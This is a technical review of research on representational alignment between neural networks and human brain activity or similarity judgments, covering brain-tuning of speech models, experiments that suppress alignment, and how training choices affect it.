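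Alignment was measured by fitting a regression to predict each voxel's response from the tuned model's representations, testing it on held-out recordings, and dividing the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the voxel's noise ceiling. In regions that process language, alignment rose by 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper showed no significant gain there, and no model improved in primary auditory cortex.

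The controls are stronger than in most of the animal studies. Alignment fell below the original model's when the team shuffled blocks of fMRI so they no longer matched the audio, and also when they used a larger speech model's representations as the target. Every version went through the same regression, so the fitting alone can't explain the difference.

Brain-tuning also improved performance on every practical task tested, including transcription and identifying speech sounds, except emotion recognition. However, tuning on a text model's representations also improved the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most, so those gains may come from learning about meaning in general.

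In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained one model on brain recordings from three people who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. Alignment rose by up to 50%. For people who had taken no part in the training, the model needed about a fifth of the usual recordings to match the original model's best score. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as many recordings as the model trained on three. The improvement carried over to 16 people in another dataset who heard a different story, although alignment with auditory cortex fell slightly.

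With enough fMRI data, brain-tuning only matched tuning on representations from the text model Llama 2 on the study's two practical tasks. Hours of scanning are therefore hard to justify for an engineer who only wants a better speech model. They are easier to justify for a neuroscientist, because neither tuning on Llama 2's representations nor extra training on the audio alone reproduced the steady rise in brain alignment that came with brain-tuning.

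*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI also improved predictions of ECoG recordings, which come from electrodes on the surface of the brain and follow activity much faster than fMRI. This suggests that the models probably learned more than the quirks of the fMRI scanner.

### Matching voxels or matching judgments

A model that accurately predicts a person's brain activity may still poorly predict which pictures that person finds similar. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with brain encoders, which predict how each voxel in one person's visual cortex will respond to a picture. It used one encoder for each of eight people, who had also arranged the same 100 pictures by similarity.

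Training needed judgments about thousands of pictures, so the team estimated them with DreamSim, the similarity measure built from the NIGHTS judgments. One version used DreamSim unchanged, to represent people in general. The other reweighted DreamSim's 1,792 features to fit each person's own arrangement. The team then fine-tuned each encoder with the loss

L = 10 · (mean squared change in voxel predictions) + 2 · (1 − r)

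where r is the correlation between the encoder's similarities and DreamSim's. The first term holds the encoder near its original predictions, and the second pulls it towards the judgments.

| | Original encoder | Tuned to people in general | Tuned to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the person's judgments | 0.192 | 0.287 | 0.377 |
| Average change in agreement | – | +119% | +190% |
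| Average change in voxel prediction accuracy | – | −7.1% | −9.2% |

The reported percentages make the gains in agreement look larger than the correlations do, since the mean correlation rose by only 49% and 96%. The reported percentages are probably averages of each person's relative gain, so a person whose correlation started near zero could raise them a lot.

Brain alignment and behavioural alignment can therefore diverge, as differences between people also show. Pairs of people with similar fMRI responses had similar original encoders, but they did not tend to make similar judgments. After tuning to each individual, differences between the encoders correlated with differences in judgments (0.51), but no longer significantly with differences in fMRI responses.

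The team did not train an encoder on shuffled judgments for comparison, so some of the lost voxel accuracy may come from fine-tuning itself. But even before any tuning, a person's measured fMRI responses correlated at only 0.146 with that person's own judgments. Scanner noise may partly explain the weak correlation, since the original encoder's cleaner predictions correlated slightly better with the judgments, at 0.198.

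## Lowering alignment, and training choices that shift it

Most researchers who lower alignment do so to test whether it affects performance. Networks that resemble people or brains often perform well, but good training data could cause both the resemblance and the performance. If performance falls when a researcher lowers alignment and keeps everything else the same, the link between the two is unlikely to be a coincidence.

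Another reason to lower alignment is that human judgment isn't always worth copying. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, list protein folding, drug design and social network analysis as fields where human representations may help little. A model should instead reflect the physical or mathematical laws of these problems. Models trained on human data can also reproduce or amplify the social biases in that data. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* adds that developers have to decide which people a system should resemble, and that a closer resemblance could make its output harder to tell from a person's. A developer who wants to avoid one bias would need to lower alignment selectively, which is harder than lowering it overall.

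### Training on the wrong answers

The gLocal procedure can also reduce a network's alignment with human judgments. For each THINGS triplet, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced the human odd-one-out choice with one of the other two objects, chosen at random. They then fitted the map using a bounded version of the loss and otherwise the same settings as before.

The resulting CLIP networks did slightly worse than the untouched ones on few-shot learning and anomaly detection, and much worse than those with the gLocal map. The team describes the outcome a little differently in their discussion, where they say the wrong answers either left the representations unchanged or made performance substantially worse.

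The harm may be slight because the wrong answers contain little information. Suppose people would split 60:30:10 over the three objects in a triplet. After the replacement, each object receives half of the answers that used to go to the other two, so the split becomes 20:35:45, which is much closer to even. A perfect fit to the human answers would lower the average loss by 0.20 compared with guessing, but a perfect fit to the wrong ones would lower it by only 0.05. That gain is so small that the penalties could easily keep the map near its starting point. The experiment is good evidence that gLocal's benefit depends on what people answered, but weak evidence that low alignment does harm.

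### Suppressing alignment during training

*The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* (2025) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained over 60 large vision models on a task while also promoting or suppressing their alignment with a reference system. One can write a loss of this general kind as

L = L_task − β · A

where L_task is the loss on the task, A is the alignment with the reference, and β is a weight. A positive β promotes alignment and a negative one suppresses it.

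The references were theoretical models, pretrained networks and brain responses. Only the brain responses could have come from humans, so a large part of the experiment doesn't measure alignment with humans. The researchers used the trained models to draw Pareto curves, which show the best task performance available at each level of alignment. For all three kinds of reference, models trained to minimise alignment performed worse than models trained to maximise it. The researchers call this the first causal evidence that alignment is functionally important.

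In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva ran a comparable experiment on language models, using human brain recordings throughout. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model on text that people had read in an fMRI scanner. Eight read a chapter of Harry Potter, and six others read stories from The Moth Radio Hour.

An added layer learned to predict the readers' brain activity from the model's representations. Gradient reversal flipped the sign of the training signal that passed from this layer back into the model, so the model changed in ways that made the prediction harder. The model also continued to train on its usual word-prediction task to preserve its general language ability.

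The control models went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, so the images no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if suppression had significantly lowered brain alignment and the two models predicted words about equally well. For BERT on the Harry Potter data, the pairs for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other language skills, the models with suppressed alignment did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the Moth data, where the procedure had removed less alignment.

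Merlin and Toneva also trained models to align more closely with the brain recordings. These brain-tuned models beat the shuffled controls in every setting, but the original pretrained models did better in some. The comparison with the controls gives the brain-tuned models an advantage, because the controls had gone through gradient reversal and the brain-tuned models had not.

### Why a cost does not prove a benefit

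Lowering alignment may have hurt performance in these experiments by removing useful features, so the results don't show that being human-like itself improves performance. For example, if both a network and the brain use edges to recognise objects, a penalty on resemblance to the brain would push the network away from using edges, and its accuracy would fall. Losing edges would lower its accuracy even if no brain used them. The vision experiment fits this explanation, since suppressing resemblance to pretrained networks also hurt performance.

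The language results have the same weakness. Activity in the brain's language regions reflects the meaning and grammar of what people read, so a model that has lost the information needed to predict that activity will probably do worse on tests of meaning and grammar. Shuffling the brain images controls for the side effects of fine-tuning and gradient reversal, but not for this loss of linguistic information. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of useful linguistic information that does not help predict brain activity.

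Even if low alignment is harmful in itself, raising alignment above its usual level may not help, because ordinary training may already provide enough. Similarly, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), which studies mismatches between how models represent images and text, acknowledges that its experiments show that misalignment can lead to failures, but not that correcting it would reduce them.

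Lowering similarity can also have little effect on accuracy. In an experiment from *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), researchers inserted a linear layer that initially left its input unchanged into the middle of a trained network. They then trained the layer to preserve accuracy while lowering the CKA similarity between the representations before and after it. Similarity fell from 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, pairs of separately trained networks joined by such a layer averaged about 0.9.

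This experiment compared a network with itself rather than with people, but it shows that a penalty can lower a similarity score without removing information the network needs. Gradient reversal, by contrast, is designed to remove information. Researchers should therefore check what information the penalty removed before attributing a drop in performance to low alignment.

### A U-shaped relation

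Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that medium alignment may be worse than either high or low alignment. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to a than to b?" Each answer is worth one bit if the two always agree about similarity. If they disagree on a fraction ε of such questions, each answer is worth only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

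bits, and the number of answers that the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. With 10% disagreement, an answer is worth 0.53 bits and the student needs about 1.9 times as many. With 30% disagreement the student needs 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers are worthless. At 90% they are worth 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them.

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 existing vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The table shows the average accuracy of the five most aligned models, the five closest to the mean alignment and the five least aligned.

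| Test images | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that classifiers often get wrong (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and statues (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Across all the models, those with alignment further from the mean in either direction tended to learn better from few examples, even after the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in one-shot performance. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment.

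These are correlations among finished models, and models of the same design tend to cluster. All the BEiT models, for example, combined very low alignment with high few-shot performance, so a few designs may account for much of the left side of the U. The test also measured distance from the models' average alignment, whereas the theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement. Those two points match only if the average model agrees with people half the time.

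Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that when high alignment is impractical, avoiding alignment may give better results. That is risky advice for someone modifying a particular network, because how the network reaches a given level of alignment also matters. The naive and gLocal maps brought CLIP equally close to human choices, but only the gLocal map improved few-shot learning. Also, not every comparison produces a U-shaped curve. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that, across vision models, alignment with human fMRI responses correlates positively with generalization.

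### Alignment and learning human values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths gradually lowered alignment in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their agents repeatedly chose from a list of described actions and received rewards that reflected people's judgments of those actions, such as how moral they were. Each agent used the similarity between actions to estimate the value of those it had not yet tried. The researchers lowered alignment by degrading this similarity structure, and the less aligned agents learned less well and chose harmful actions more often while learning.

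This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the rewards came from human judgments, which gave human-like similarities a built-in advantage. The result supports alignment for learning what people value, but provides little evidence about tasks where people's opinions don't define success.

### Experiments with coarser labels

Alignment can also change without any penalty on similarity. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) raised it by training networks on fewer classes. They ran ImageNet through a pretrained network, such as CLIP, and found the direction along which its representations varied most. They split the images at the median along this direction to get two classes, and along the next two directions as well to get eight. They trained networks from scratch on these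 labels and compared them with networks trained in the same way on the usual 1,000 classes.

With as few as eight classes, the new networks matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks in alignment with high-level visual cortex, in both people and macaques. They also agreed more closely with human similarity judgments than the 1,000-class networks and much larger pretrained models, including CLIP itself. Agreement improved over 1,000-class training for 82% of the THINGS objects. Training with coarse labels on 10,000 images, about 1% of the training set, produced better agreement with human judgments than 1,000-class training on the full set. The advantage also held for three more modern network designs.

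Alignment also depended on how the coarse classes were defined. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by their raw pixels, the networks' alignment with high-level visual cortex fell below that of an untrained network. Pixel similarities could replace mouse V1 when the goal was robustness, but they failed here. Eight handmade classes, which combined the distinctions natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, worked much better. Networks trained on them matched networks trained on 1,000 classes on human fMRI and beat them on similarity judgments, though they did slightly worse than networks trained on CLIP-derived classes.

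The networks were trained without similarity judgments, but their labels still contained human knowledge. CLIP had learned from human-written captions, and for the handmade classes a language model proposed labels that the researchers checked. The choice of test items also favours this method. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that when images span many categories, CKA mostly measures agreement about the categories rather than about individual images. RSA on the varied THINGS objects probably has a similar bias. Training on eight broad groups does not directly train a network to tell a beagle from a foxhound, and Mehta and Bonner accept that fine-grained recognition needs further learning.

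Training can also raise alignment with one visual area while lowering it with another. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) tracked networks trained with four learning rules and compared them with fMRI data from three people. A single pass through the training images lowered alignment with primary visual cortex (V1) under every rule. With backpropagation, the standard rule, the correlation with V1 fell by 0.08, while alignment with a later, object-selective area rose slightly.

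### Comparisons of existing models

The evidence on model size and several other training choices comes from existing models. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) used a public collection of vision transformers trained with many different settings. They measured how far each model's representation of an image moved when the image was distorted, for example by blur or noise, then correlated those distances with people's ratings of the same distortions.

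Models agreed less with people when they were larger, had seen each training image more times, or were trained with stronger regularization or stronger data augmentation. Data augmentation alters training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. Increasing the number of distinct images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same.

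The team attributes the effect of repetition to overfitting. Augmentation may instead teach a network to ignore changes that people readily notice. This would lower its agreement with people about distortions, but not necessarily about what objects are. Longer training can also raise some kinds of alignment. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that vision models' alignment with the brain rose throughout training and reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of the training samples. Task performance improved later. This order could mean that alignment helps performance, or only that general visual features develop first.

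Among language models, instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) has the clearest association with higher alignment. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 models on 128 THINGS objects. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then measured how well that space matched one built from human judgments. Instruction-tuned models matched significantly better (t = 5.11), while parameter count had limited influence.

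The researchers inferred each model's representations from its answers, so the advantage of instruction-tuned models may partly reflect better question answering. A model without instruction tuning may respond erratically to the prompt and so appear less aligned than its internal representations are. Comparing a model's internal representations before and after tuning would help distinguish better alignment from better question answering.
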